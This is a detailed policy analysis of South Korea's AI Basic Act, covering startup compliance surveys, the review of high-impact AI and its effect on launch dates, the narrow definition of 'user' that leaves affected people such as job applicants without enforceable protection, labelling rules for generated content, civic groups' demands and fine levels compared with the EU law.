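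Both sides have a point, because a company can be sure that a law is coming without knowing what it will require of its own product. Three months after the vote, the Center for Free Enterprise, a pro-market think tank in Seoul, reported that companies thought the Act had somewhat reduced policy uncertainty and that they expected more government support (*AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*, 2025). They also feared that the definition of high-impact AI was so vague that it would cover far too much.

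Companies had a year's notice of the law, but only a few months' notice of the draft details and one day's notice of the final decree and guidelines. The draft enforcement decree was open for comment until 22 December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. Two days later, the ministry named five issues that had drawn many objections, including who counts as an AI business and how the ministry would confirm that a system is high-impact. MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025) reported that the ministry planned only minor changes.

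Lim Jung-wook is co-head of Startup Alliance, a group that supports startups and lobbies for them. In Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026), Lim said many founders were frustrated and were asking, "why do we have to be the first to do this?"

### The survey of 101 startups

Startup Alliance also produced the figure that critics of the Act quote most, that 98% of AI startups were unprepared for it. The group published its findings on 3 December 2025, seven weeks before the Act took effect. Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"* reports that, of 101 startups, 2% had a response plan and were preparing, 48.5% did not know the details and had not prepared, and 48.5% knew about the law but considered their measures insufficient.

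These shares add up to 99%. In a sample of 101, they correspond to two companies, 49 and 49, and the newspaper does not give the remaining company's answer. The headline figure covers every company except the two with a plan, while 97% described themselves as unprepared or insufficiently prepared. The difference is trivial, but later accounts changed the meaning more. Jie wrote that 98% "had yet to initiate formal compliance steps, citing unclear guidance". But a company that considers its measures insufficient may well have taken some, and companies complained about unclear standards when describing the burden of particular provisions, not when explaining why they had no plan. Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act*, which covered a discussion that Startup Alliance co-hosted at the National Assembly, gave the result as "Only 2% of Companies Prepared for Compliance".

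The survey behind the December figures may have been run in September. *스타트업이 기대하는 AI 정책 방향* (2025), by Lee Ji-young of Startup Alliance, reported in October on a survey of startups' views on AI policy that also had 101 respondents. That survey ran online from 10 to 19 September through Remember, a business-networking platform. The matching number suggests that the December figures came from the same respondents, though Asia Business Daily later dated the survey to December. If September is right, the companies answered within two weeks of the ministry's first draft decree. Either way, they answered before the decree was final, and a small company could reasonably wait for the final text before paying a lawyer to read it.

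The September sample also leaned toward well-funded startups. It included 17 companies at the seed stage, with under 500 million won (about 340,000 dollars) in investment, but 46 at Series B or later, with at least 5 billion won. Better-funded companies should find it easier to hire compliance staff, so the true share of startups with a plan might have been even lower. But the sample was small, and two out of 101 is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%. That range assumes a random sample, which an online survey on a networking platform probably didn't provide.

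Businesses often prepare little before a technology law takes effect. *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*, a study by the Dutch chamber of commerce (KVK), found that only 2–3% of entrepreneurs were actively preparing for the EU AI Act and that half did not know it existed. The comparison is rough because the Dutch survey covered businesses in general, many of which may have had little reason to prepare. Still, the Dutch result makes it harder to blame the South Korean figure on anything peculiar to South Korea's law or on how early it came.

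Asked which provision they expected to restrict them most, 27.7% of companies chose the reliability and safety certification system, 23.8% dataset transparency, 17.8% the designation, registration and verification of high-risk AI, and 15.8% the labelling of generative output. But certification under the Act is voluntary, as ITIF explains, and the government may help small companies pay for it. The duty to explain training data applies only to high-impact systems. More than half of the respondents therefore chose provisions that would bind few or none of them. This supports the complaint that companies did not understand the law, but it also suggests that some of the burden they feared does not exist.

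The September survey also suggests that startups care more about funding than about changing the Act. Lee Ji-young asked which government policies they had the highest hopes for. Investment and financial support was among the top three choices of 62.4%, compared with 48.5% for regulatory reform, which included revising the Act. Global cooperation included Seoul's ambition to set international standards, but only one of the 101 companies put it first, so startups are evidently not asking for the influence abroad that officials hope for.

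Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since the Act took effect. Awareness has probably improved, because government briefings for small firms drew more than 300 people in person and around 9,000 online, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of SMEs and Startups to Continue AI Policy Briefings*.

### One startup and its launch date

A startup that planned to start selling software for scoring job applicants on 1 March 2027 would first have to decide whether the software is high-impact AI. *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (Lee Geun-woo, 2026) explains how to do this. Lee is a lawyer at the Seoul firm Yoon & Yang, which advises companies on the Act and so makes money from the Act being difficult, but the account is careful and mostly follows the ministry's guidelines.

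The startup first checks whether its customers use the AI in a field on the Act's list, regardless of the startup's own industry. Hiring is on the list. The startup then has to judge how significant the AI's effect is. Under the guidelines, this depends on the extent, severity and frequency of the risk, what happens if the system malfunctions, and how much a human really intervenes. Lee contrasts software that corrects spelling in a CV, which only assists a person, with software that ranks applicants, which in effect decides who is rejected.

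The startup might answer that its customers make the final decision, but Lee warns that this may not be enough. If a recruiter copies the ranking, a person's name on the approval form does little to show that a person decided, and a screen with only an "approve" button may even be evidence that the review was a formality. The same software might therefore be high-impact at one employer and not at another, and the startup cannot see how carefully each customer reads the scores.

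Whatever the startup concludes, it needs a written record of its reasons to prove that it carried out the review. If it is still unsure, it can ask the ministry. The help desk, which the ministry runs with an industry association, gives free advice and aims to answer general questions within 72 hours and legal ones within 14 days, according to Digital Today. But the help desk does not rule on whether a system is high-impact. To get a ruling, the startup must file a formal request online with a description of the product and an outline of its training data.

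The ministry then has 30 days to reply, which it can extend by another 30 in complex cases. A company that disagrees with the answer can ask for a second look, which takes longer still. If the answer is yes, the startup has to prepare the measures in Article 34 before it launches:

- a plan for managing risks, for instance that the software marks down applicants with career breaks
- a way to explain the main criteria behind a score and to outline the training data
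- a plan for protecting users
- a named human supervisor with published contact details
- records of all this, which the draft decree told operators to keep for five years

The draft also required operators to publish the main points of their risk and user protection plans, leaving out trade secrets, as ITIF reports.

Suppose the startup files its request on 1 February 2027, the ministry takes all the time it is allowed, and the Article 34 measures would take six weeks. Six weeks is a guess, and a company without a lawyer might need longer.

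| What happens | Earliest launch |
|---|---|
| The startup relies on its own review | 1 March, as planned |
| The ministry answers no after 30 days | 3 March |
| The ministry extends the review, then answers no | 2 April |
| The ministry answers yes after 30 days | 14 April |
| The ministry extends the review, then answers yes | 14 May |

In the worst case, the launch comes more than ten weeks late. To be sure of launching on time, the startup would have to file by 19 November 2026. It could also prepare the Article 34 measures while it waits, which would save up to six weeks but waste the work if the answer is no. Lee advises companies to build the ministry's reply time into their launch plans, which is easier for a company that plans a year ahead than for one that changes its product every month. ITIF points out that neither the Act nor the draft decree specified whether a company must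 repeat the review after a significant update, which is another difficulty for fast-moving companies.

However, the startup does not have to wait. The Act requires it to review its product, but not to obtain the ministry's confirmation or any official approval before launching. If it wrongly decides that the product is not high-impact, it will probably face an order to correct the violation. It might also face a fine of up to 30 million won for failing to tell users that the product was high-impact. Ten weeks without revenue could easily cost a startup more than that. The rational choice may be to launch on time and keep good records, unless a large customer insists on seeing the ministry's answer before signing.

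Some startups seem to do the reverse. In Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*, Jung Joo-yeon of Startup Alliance described a growing tendency to assume from the start of development that a product is high-impact. The article also describes a startup whose only policy employee could do almost nothing else while working through 420 pages of rules and guidelines. Another startup's representative said that asking the government for help and handing over internal documents were "completely different matters". The help desk promises confidentiality in principle, but a small company's caution is understandable because it has little to protect except its technology.

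### How much the narrow reading helps

The ministry's narrow reading of the high-impact class is a good answer to much of this, since nothing on the market in January 2026 fell within it. If the ministry still reads the class that way, it would probably tell the startup that its product isn't high-impact, and the startup could launch without any of the Article 34 measures. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, describes the ministry's approach as "minimum regulation". Investigations are also on hold during the grace period, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations.

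But companies outside the high-impact class still have to review their products to establish that. A startup selling hiring software, for example, has to compare its product with the guidelines and write up its reasons, even if the ministry would quickly decide that the product is not high-impact. The narrow reading spares companies the largest burden, but many more of them still have the smaller burden of this review.

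The ministry's guideline is also only an interpretation of the Act, and officials can revise it much more quickly than the Assembly can amend a law. A company that built its product around the ministry's view of January 2026 would have little protection if a serious accident changed that view, even though officials promised that companies would not be caught unprepared later. In Jo Byeo-ri (2026), *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, says that the phrase "significant impact" can mean different things depending on one's point of view, and wants the criteria set out in the Act itself or a binding decree instead of a ministry notice.

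Ten months into the Act, specialists still disagreed about whom it covers. At a seminar in November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, said that a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans could argue that it is not an AI business operator, because it provides customers with loans, not AI. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that Kang did not endorse this argument and wanted lawmakers to rule it out. The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, had the opposite worry. In October it asked for 19 changes to the Act and complained that AI for purely internal use faced the same regulation as services for customers, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). The Act's text apparently doesn't settle whether it covers internal systems.

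Kang had similar doubts about insurance premiums, automated investment and personnel decisions other than hiring. Kang said companies are considering whether to create a separate "medium-risk" group for services that are not high-impact but might harm consumers. That would be sensible and might protect people the Act does not cover, but the companies would be paying for safeguards that the Act does not clearly require.

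Even a clear Act would settle only part of a company's legal position. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, notes that privacy, copyright and trade secret law still apply, along with the rules of each industry. In November Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of the National AI Strategy Council, promised to deal with this by giving ministries a common direction, centred on the Act, for writing and amending their own laws, and said companies should be able to predict the rules (ETNews, 2026). Lawmakers are making that harder. They introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Some would relax duties, while another would class AI that assigns work to employees as high-impact. Most such bills may fail, but a company planning a product for 2028 cannot know which ones will pass.

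### A sound half and a blunt half

ITIF makes the fullest argument that the Act's defects lie in its regulation, not in the idea of a national AI law. In a September 2025 report, it supports a single strategy under the president and public investment in data, skills, research and computing. It argues that private companies underinvest in these because much of the benefit goes to others. Technology companies partly fund ITIF and would gain from most of its proposals, but its arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

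ITIF's criticism of the regulatory half starts with the definition of an AI system, which covers anything "AI-based" that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with some autonomy. ITIF fears that this includes ordinary software, even a statistical model in a spreadsheet. ITIF would limit the term to machine-learning systems whose parameters are unknown to the provider or the user. The existing definition is broad, but this matters less than ITIF suggests because hardly any duties follow from being an AI system alone. Most depend on whether the system is generative, high-impact or extremely large, and a spreadsheet that predicts sales is none of these. A simple statistical model used to refuse people loans might be high-impact, and it isn't obvious why applicants should have less protection because the bank understands the formula.

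ITIF's stronger objection is that the duties for high-impact AI regulate paperwork instead of results. A company can write a risk plan, appoint a supervisor and file its records while its software goes on rejecting good applicants. ITIF wants each ministry to set measurable outcomes for its sector, and the national standards institute to design tests for them. For the startup with the hiring software, this might mean a maximum gap in error rates between groups of applicants. If officials published that limit in advance, the startup could test its product and know whether it complied, which is harder to do when the rule says only "significant impact".

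But someone would have to choose the numbers and test the systems. The National Information Society Agency has eight people handling high-impact AI for the ministry, all of whom have other duties. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*, reports that the agency's head admitted staffing was inadequate and said he would consider adding people. An agency that can barely staff a system of plans and records is not ready to measure the performance of hiring software across the economy. For the most powerful systems, ITIF relies on evaluation after launch, so companies would learn of a problem only once they had customers, which is what officials say early rules should prevent.

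Since ITIF wrote its report, the government has softened the regulatory half of the law. The ministry has adopted a grace period, as ITIF recommended, and interpreted the high-impact class narrowly. The final decree also does not identify very large models by training compute alone, which ITIF had criticised as a poor guide to danger. Much of the text is still blunt, but it has so far led to few orders or fines against companies.

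ITIF's one serious complaint about the Act's support measures, which it otherwise likes, is that Article 17 gives small and medium-sized companies priority. It wants the Assembly to remove this priority so that larger firms, which do most of the investing and exporting, get their share of support. Startup Alliance wants the law to take more account of company size. In September 2026 its co-chair asked lawmakers for rules "proportional to company size and actual risk", according to Money Today's *From AI to entrepreneurial second chances... 12 startup issues* (2026). The two positions concern different halves of the Act, support and compliance. Support can favour small firms while compliance still burdens them more, because reading 420 pages takes a company of ten people about as long as a company of ten thousand.

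The promotion also may not depend much on the Act. ITIF itself reports that the government's AI budget was to rise from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion in 2026, and the government drew up that increase before the Act took effect. The Act does require a national plan every three years. The first, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026) from the National AI Strategy Council and the science ministry, covers 2026 to 2028. But the council had already set the plan's direction in September 2025, and the president, who wanted to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, would presumably have had a plan without the Act.

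Government spending hardly supports the fear that regulation is crowding out the promotion of AI. The science ministry's budget for 2027 puts more than 6 trillion won into AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion into AI safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1. Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker from the governing party, obtained the figures, which appear in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (Park Jong-jin, 2026). They suggest that if either half of the Act is taking funding from the other, it is the promotional half. They don't measure what companies spend on compliance, which appears in no government budget.

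### Traces of an effect in 2026

The best figures so far come from the help desk, which received 172 inquiries in its first ten days. Digital Today's *MSIT publishes casebook for AI Basic Act help desk* puts the total after about ten weeks at 552. Of these, 290 came online, and the desk answered most of them within an average of one day. Weekly inquiries fell from 132 in the first week to 44 in the ninth, which the ministry took as a sign that companies understood the law better.

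Jo reports that the desk had received 461 online questions by late September, so the weekly rate had continued to fall, from around 29 in the first ten weeks to six or seven. Companies may understand the rules better, but they may also see little reason to hurry while there are no fines, or the worried ones may have hired lawyers instead.

The mix of questions is more informative than the number. In the first ten days, 16 of the 94 online questions, or 17%, were about confirming high-impact status, according to Digital Today. By September it was 117 of 461, or 25%. Questions about notices and labels were still the most common, with 212, but their share had fallen from 56% to 46%. Companies seem to be working out what to put on a chatbot's opening screen, but they keep asking what counts as high-impact. That fits the complaints from lawyers and is some evidence against the officials' claim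 in the area where the Act is most ambitious. However, these are questions to a help desk, not formal requests for confirmation. The number of companies that have filed such requests, and the time the ministry took to answer, would be a far better test of the 30-day timetable.

Evidence of delayed launches is weaker. Jie reported before the Act took effect that some firms had put off products and updates because they were unsure of the rules, but named no firms and gave no number. Such delays, if real, may be temporary. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a July paper sponsored by the Korea Foundation, found that the Act still faced implementation problems, and the business newspaper Edaily (2026) reported that month that industry was still questioning the high-impact criteria. Neither source gives a count of products that launched late or never launched.

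Large companies do not appear to be delaying their use of AI. Samsung announced in June 2026 that it would introduce AI into the work of all its affiliates, according to the consultancy Samil PwC's *AI는 보이는 것보다 크다* (2026). But Samsung can afford a compliance department, and a company that uses AI in its own offices faces different questions from a startup that sells it.

No study appears to have isolated the Act's effect on startups, investment or innovation. Comparing startup funding before and after January 2026 would also capture the effects of a tripled government AI budget and rapid progress in the technology. International rankings don't isolate the Act's effect either. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report that compares countries on models, research and investment, draws mostly on data from the previous calendar year, so its 2026 edition largely describes South Korea before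 the Act took effect. A change in South Korea's rank in later editions could also reflect what other countries did.

A better study would compare South Korean startups that sell AI for hiring, lending or health care with similar startups outside the listed fields, and see whether the first group launched later or raised less money after January 2026. The grace period would make any difference smaller, so the study would need to continue after it ends. Kim reports that in November, Chung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service called for a similar assessment, covering the social and economic effects of new AI rules before lawmakers add any. The government is surveying 500 companies, with results due in December 2026. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), in *AI가 일자리에 미칠 영향 조사한다면서⋯노동자는 뺐다*, describes the survey as a study of AI's effects on society and jobs, so it will probably reveal little about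 how the Act affects companies.

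## Whom the Act protects and whether it does enough

In July 2026, the Stimson Center reported complaints from startups that the Act is too burdensome for them and from civic groups that it does too little for everyone else. In 2025, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min called the first draft of the enforcement decree "largely an empty shell" and said it was designed to spare companies any real burden (Min (2025), in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*).

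A law can draw criticism from both sides without striking a fair balance, because it can give companies paperwork that does little for the people AI might harm. Several critics think the Act does this, and they blame its use of the word "user".

### The employer and the applicant

The Act defines users as those who receive an AI product or service, and most of its duties, including the advance notice and the user protection plan, are owed to them. It uses a separate term, "affected person", for someone affected by an AI system's output, such as a patient whose scan the system reads. Under the Act's opening principles, affected people should be able to get a clear explanation, but no company risks an order or a fine for withholding one. According to Park, the only regulation that protects them is the impact assessment in Article 35, which operators merely have to "endeavor" to carry out.

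Park illustrates the difference with a hiring case. Company A develops a tool that screens job applicants, and company B resells it unchanged. Company C uses the tool to fill a vacancy, and D applies for the job.

| Party | Under the EU law | Under the ministry's reading of the Korean Act |
|---|---|---|
| A, the developer | Provider: must meet the main high-risk duties, which are there to protect D | AI business operator: owes the Article 34 measures to C |
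| B, the reseller | Distributor: has lighter duties, such as those on the CE mark | AI business operator: owes C many of the same measures as A |
| C, the employer | Deployer: must protect D and tell D about the AI | User: A and B must protect C, and C owes D nothing |
| D, the applicant | Affected person: A and C must protect D | Affected person: nobody owes D anything enforceable |

The European duties for hiring tools will not apply until December 2027, so for now these two laws give D little more protection in Berlin than in Seoul. Europe will then hold employers accountable to applicants, which South Korea has decided not to do.

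The ministry reached this result by interpreting the term "AI business operator". One kind of operator provides products or services built on somebody else's AI, and lawyers first thought this included employers like C, which use a tool they have bought. The ministry's guideline instead emphasizes the word "provide". C provides no AI to anyone, so it is not an operator, and because it receives the tool from B, it is a user. Park explains that the ministry was worried about burdening every industry at once. Under the lawyers' first reading, any company with an AI tool in its personnel department might have had duties under the Act.

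Suppose the tool marks down people with gaps in their careers, and C turns down D, who spent three years raising a child. Under the ministry's guidelines, operators should gather feedback from users, act on it, and try to compensate users after an incident. The user here is C, who does not have to tell D that software scored the application or explain the low score. The guidelines therefore give C some recourse if the tool's mistakes lead C to reject good candidates, but they give D none.

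Park, who generally wants lighter regulation, thinks this reading protects the wrong parties. Park argues that AI affects people whether or not they have a contract, and that environmental laws protect everyone a risky product might harm, including people who never bought it. The reading protects hospitals, nuclear plant operators and railway companies, which can protect themselves through their contracts with the developer, but not patients, people who live near the plant or passengers. Park suspects that the ministry carried over a habit from telecoms regulation, where the law has good reason to protect even business customers because they can't do without the network. AI developers rarely have that much power over the companies that buy from them.

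The guideline also makes A and B responsible for human supervision, though they will probably never see D's application. For decisions that affect people's rights, Park would give the job to the deployer, because it makes the final decision. Park also thinks the guideline overregulates resellers like B, although the draft decree that Min reviewed let a company skip separate measures if the original developer had already taken them.

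D might still benefit indirectly. A hiring tool counts as high-impact because it could affect people's basic rights, so A's risk plan ought to cover unfair rejections. If A finds and removes the bias against career gaps, D benefits. But D cannot demand any of this, and the Act does not require C to do anything about a warning from A.

Even this indirect benefit depends on the tool being high-impact, and according to Park's summary, the ministry's guideline counts hiring as high-impact only if it is fully automated. If one of C's recruiters really decides, A and B would probably not owe anyone the Article 34 measures. Yet a recruiter who trusts a biased score can harm D as much as a fully automated tool can.

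A digital rights advocate and an American technology trade group both object to the Act's definition of "user", for different reasons. In an interview by Kim Seong-i (2026), *'영향받는 자'의 권리*, Chang Yeo-kyeong, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights in Seoul, called the exemption of hospitals and companies that use AI the Act's biggest problem. The trade group, CCIA (2025), asked the ministry in its comments on the draft decree to separate developers' duties from deployers' and to limit "user" to the final recipient of a product, which would leave out companies that build AI into their own services. That change would relieve developers of protecting other businesses, but it would not obviously help D, who receives no AI product.

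### The bank that builds its own tool

The employer in Park's example at least buys its tool from companies that the Act covers. In Kang Ji-won's example from November 2026, the bank has no such supplier because it develops its own AI to score loan applications. If the bank is right that it provides loans and not AI, there is no operator and no user, and the Act's duties do not apply.

One of those duties is to tell people that AI is involved. According to Kim Dong-won's report of the talk, Kang stressed that loan applicants need to know about the AI before they can challenge a result or ask for redress.

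The ministry's guideline gives the bank's argument some support. Park reports that the guideline excludes companies that use AI internally for their own business and those that supply only the AI's output. But it also counts certain loan reviews as high-impact if AI significantly affects them, which is a broader test than the one it uses for hiring. The ministry can hardly have meant to list loan reviews and then exempt banks that write their own software. If the argument succeeded, it would wrongly reward banks for building their own tools. A small lender that bought a scoring tool would at least have a supplier with legal duties, but no one would have those duties for a tool that a large bank built itself. Under the EU law, building the tool would not exempt the bank, because a company that puts its own system into service for its own use counts as a provider.

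Loan applicants have some protection outside the Act. Yang Seung-yeop (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, points to Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which gives people rights of consent and information about AI that uses their data. These rights should cover both the loan applicant and D, since they do not depend on who counts as an AI business operator. Min says privacy law, which has a well-established enforcement agency, is the only South Korean law with enough enforcement power to deal with AI. Min works for a privacy consultancy and may overrate privacy law. It can help an applicant find out what a bank did with personal data, but it is less suited to making the bank test its model for errors or put a competent person in charge of it.

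The Act contains little about compensation for people who discover that an AI system has harmed them. Chung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service told the same seminar that the Act does not deal adequately with redress, or with how a developer and the company running a system should share the blame. Chung expects AI agents, which carry out tasks for people, to make blame harder to assign. An agent may take many steps in a short time, and a model that worked when the developer supplied it may develop a fault after an update. Chung wants companies to keep records that let investigators reconstruct an accident, and wants lawmakers to consider how existing damages law and insurance would apply. Records would also help D, who would otherwise have to prove what happened inside somebody else's software.

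### How labelling works

The labelling rules go furthest towards protecting people who are not users, although the text of Article 31 does not make this obvious. A person who types a request into an image generator already knows that a machine will make the picture. The people who need a label are those who see the picture later. The ministry dealt with this by asking for more as the content moves further from the tool, as Park describes. For an image service, the rules work like this:

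1. Before anyone uses the service, the operator must disclose that it runs on generative AI. It can do so on packaging, in the terms of use, in a manual, on the screen or on a notice in a shop.
2. While a picture stays inside the service, a line of text or a logo on the screen is enough. The picture itself needs no mark.
3. When somebody downloads or shares the picture, a mark has to go with it. People may be able to see or hear the mark, or only software may be able to read it. An operator that chooses the software-readable kind must also give at least one visible or audible notice.
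4. If the picture is realistic enough to pass for a real one, the mark has to be one that people can recognise, such as a logo on the image.

The rules similarly let an operator label text with a notice at the top of the document or a software-readable mark in the file's metadata. The chair of the Assembly's science committee told the ministry to require the extra notice in step 3. Park sees no good reason for it, since the person downloading the picture knows where it came from. The rules are looser for cartoons than for realistic pictures. Webtoons (comics drawn for phone screens) and animation may carry invisible watermarks, according to KoreaTechDesk, which also reports complaints that an "AI-generated" label lowers the value of creative work.

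South Korea has good reasons to want labels on AI-generated content. The Stimson Center cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of South Koreans relied on YouTube as their main source of news. Before the 2025 presidential election, AI-generated pictures showed the candidate Lee Jae-myung bowing to a statue of Mao Zedong. A clear mark on such a picture would warn people who come across it by chance and might otherwise pass it on. Adding the mark also costs little, at least for a company that already puts its logo on everything it produces. The ministry defends the rule as a "minimum safeguard".

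Labelling works less well against people who intend to deceive. Anyone can crop a logo out of a picture, and ZDNet Korea complained in an October 2026 headline that people can simply erase watermarks. A user who does this does not breach the Act, because its labelling rules apply only to operators. Park points out that ordinary users make most deepfakes, so the Act does not cover their main source.

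At a briefing for games companies in August 2026, Jung Ho-sun, a lawyer at Yoon & Yang, divided people into four tiers: developers, companies that offer services built on AI, mere users, and affected people. Only the first two have to label anything. A studio that uses a commercial AI tool to draw concept art is probably a mere user, but it becomes an operator if it puts AI-driven characters into the game. Jung thought it excessive to require a mark on every screenshot players take and suggested a general notice on the loading screen, according to Moon Young-soo (2026), in *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?*. This is a law firm's advice to potential clients, and the ministry might disagree. If the advice is right, players could share screenshots of realistic AI-generated scenes outside the game with no mark on them.

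Hong Ji-hu (2026), in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백*, reports a criticism from Park Ji-yeon, who heads the technology and media group at the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, that social networks and streaming services have no labelling duty either, although most people would see a fake there. The article's headline calls for a separate law to cover platforms. Kim Mi-jeong (2026), in *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화*, reports that after the EU published more detailed transparency guidance in the summer of 2026, others urged South Korea to divide responsibility between those who develop, operate and distribute AI, and to spell out the exemptions. Lawmakers have introduced bills that would do part of this. According to Ahn, one would have developers add machine-readable marks and service companies add visible ones, and another would exempt simple edits such as colour correction.

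Any new duty would probably work best if it fell on platforms. A platform can check millions of uploads for hidden marks, whereas the ministry cannot track down everyone who crops a picture. But a platform can only find marks that are still there, so it would miss pictures that have lost their marks and pictures from tools that never added one.

Labels do not help some victims of AI-generated images. In January 2026, xAI's model Grok could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The Stimson Center notes that the Act would have required a watermark on the result, which does nothing for the person in the photograph. It adds that xAI could be fined for omitting the watermark, though under the Act's penalty rules this would happen only if xAI defied an order.

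South Korea has other laws against the worst deepfakes. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake to distribute it can face five years in prison and a fine of about 50 million won, which is more than the Act's maximum fine for an AI company. A 2024 law also made it a crime to view such material, and an amendment to the election law that year banned election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. Critics who call the Act useless against deepfakes should take these laws into account. But these laws punish the people who make or watch deepfakes, and don't set out what the company behind the tool should do to prevent them.

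### What the civic groups and the Commission asked for

The Act contains none of the outright bans that civic groups had wanted. On 21 December 2025, the National Human Rights Commission issued an opinion on the draft decree, saying that uses that other countries prohibit, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, should at least count as high-impact AI. A coalition of unions, consumer groups and digital rights organisations set out the Commission's demands and backed them in a joint statement, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025).

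High-impact status would have left emotion recognition legal but required its suppliers to write a risk plan and appoint a human supervisor. The ministry does not seem to have accepted even this. Park's list of the uses in the final guideline does not include emotion recognition, and Min, commenting on the earlier draft, noted that the government could have added fields by decree but chose not to. The Act would therefore probably not hinder an employer that wants software to judge from workers' faces whether they are paying attention.

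The Commission also wanted the decree to protect affected people, and named job applicants, patients and loan applicants. The final guidelines kept the ministry's reading of "user", so this demand failed too. Chang would go much further than the Commission. In the interview with Kim Seong-i, Chang proposed rights at three levels:

- over data: to know that a company has trained AI on one's data, and to opt out
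- over algorithms: to receive an explanation, with a duty on companies to document their systems and a power for regulators to investigate
- over the long-term effects of AI in each sector

The right to an explanation is the easiest to add, because operators of high-impact AI already have to prepare explanations and would only need to give them to different people. An opt-out from training would be a much bigger change. Developers would have to trace one person's data through enormous datasets, and the government is trying to make training data easier to obtain. The long-term effects of AI on fields such as nursing or teaching matter a great deal, but it is hard to see what an individual could claim from a particular company for them.

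The Commission also wanted operators to keep their documents for ten years instead of five, and to be required to cooperate, where the draft only required them to make an effort. It asked that operators repeat impact assessments before significantly changing what a system does, and that public bodies have a legal basis for requesting the paperwork. Finally, it asked the ministry to remove exceptions to government investigations from the decree because they had no basis in the Act. People who don't favour strict regulation could support this last request too, since it follows from the ordinary legal principle that a decree should not take away what the Assembly has enacted.

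The Commission was also worried about the exemption for defence and national security. The draft decree let the head of the National Intelligence Service, the defence minister and the police commissioner decide which systems qualify. The Commission considered this too broad and arbitrary, and wanted the National AI Strategy Council to deliberate on each exclusion. Its concern has some basis, because agencies would decide whether the Act applied to systems they would use themselves. The Council may not be very independent either, because it exists to promote AI as well as to coordinate policy.

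### Who should watch the ministry

Independent oversight is the demand that would change the most. The science ministry promotes the AI industry, wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. In *AI Governance and Information Rights*, an interview published in June 2026 by the Heinrich Böll Stiftung, a German political foundation, Chang objected that only the ministry and its agencies review assessments of AI's effect on basic rights, and that they do so in private. Chang wants the Human Rights Commission to take part, and in the earlier interview also wanted people affected by a system to have a say in assessing it.

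South Korean activists have historical reasons to distrust this kind of arrangement. In 1990 a soldier, Yoon Seok-yang, revealed files on floppy disks showing that the military was watching civilians. The case led to the country's first lawsuit over personal data, and in 1998 the Supreme Court recognised citizens' rights over their information. The movement that grew out of the case helped bring about the 2011 privacy law, which now gives loan applicants some protection from AI.

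Chang also said that nobody consulted the Commission on the assessment provisions. This is somewhat too strong if it refers to the whole process, because the Commission published opinions on both the bill and the draft decree, and the ministry had the second opinion a month before it issued the final decree. Chang's complaint that the ministry did not act on the Commission's views is better supported. The ministry kept its reading of "user" and left the threshold for very large models at 10²⁶ operations, although the Commission had asked for 10²⁵.

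The coalition also suspected that the ministry listens mainly to industry. On 24 December 2025, two days after public comments closed, the ministry held a session to explain the decree. The coalition inferred that the session was mainly for industry, but acknowledged that the public did not know what happened there.

Chang's best example of why this matters comes from the government's AI action plan, not the Act. The plan proposes putting AI care robots in elderly people's homes. This would help them stay out of nursing homes, which cost the state more, and would create a market for South Korean robots. Chang says officials treated the scheme as industrial policy and largely set aside whether it would improve care, because the welfare ministry had little influence. Chang adds that about 80% of the Strategy Council's members were men and that very few represented citizens or workers. The Commission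 had asked for the Council to include human rights experts alongside those from industry and technology.

The Commission is good at judging discrimination and privacy, but if it had a seat, it would need engineers to tell whether a train's control system is safe. Including it would probably also slow the process down, and companies already complain about waiting for the ministry's answers. Still, support for bringing in other bodies extends beyond activists. The Stimson Center wants the science ministry to define high-impact AI together with the ministries responsible for each sector, and even ITIF, which thinks the Act is too heavy, wants a bigger role for those ministries. Chang's coalition, which formed in late March 2026 and focuses mainly on the Act, would presumably settle for that as a start, provided the welfare and labour ministries had a real vote.

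### Thirty million won

Civic groups also want penalties that large companies would notice. Under the South Korean Act, a company that supplies a hiring tool and neglects its duties would pay at most 30 million won. For a company with an annual turnover of 1 trillion won (about 670 million US dollars), that is 0.003% of turnover. The EU law sets the maximum for breaches of its high-risk rules at 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The same company could therefore pay up to 30 billion won under the EU law, a thousand times the South Korean maximum.

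The Stimson Center uses a different figure, the EU's top fine of 35 million euros. That fine is for banned practices, which have no counterpart in South Korea's law, so the 3% tier is a fairer comparison. Neither law would produce a fine for the hiring tool in December 2026, because South Korea will still be in its grace period and the European duties will still be a year away.

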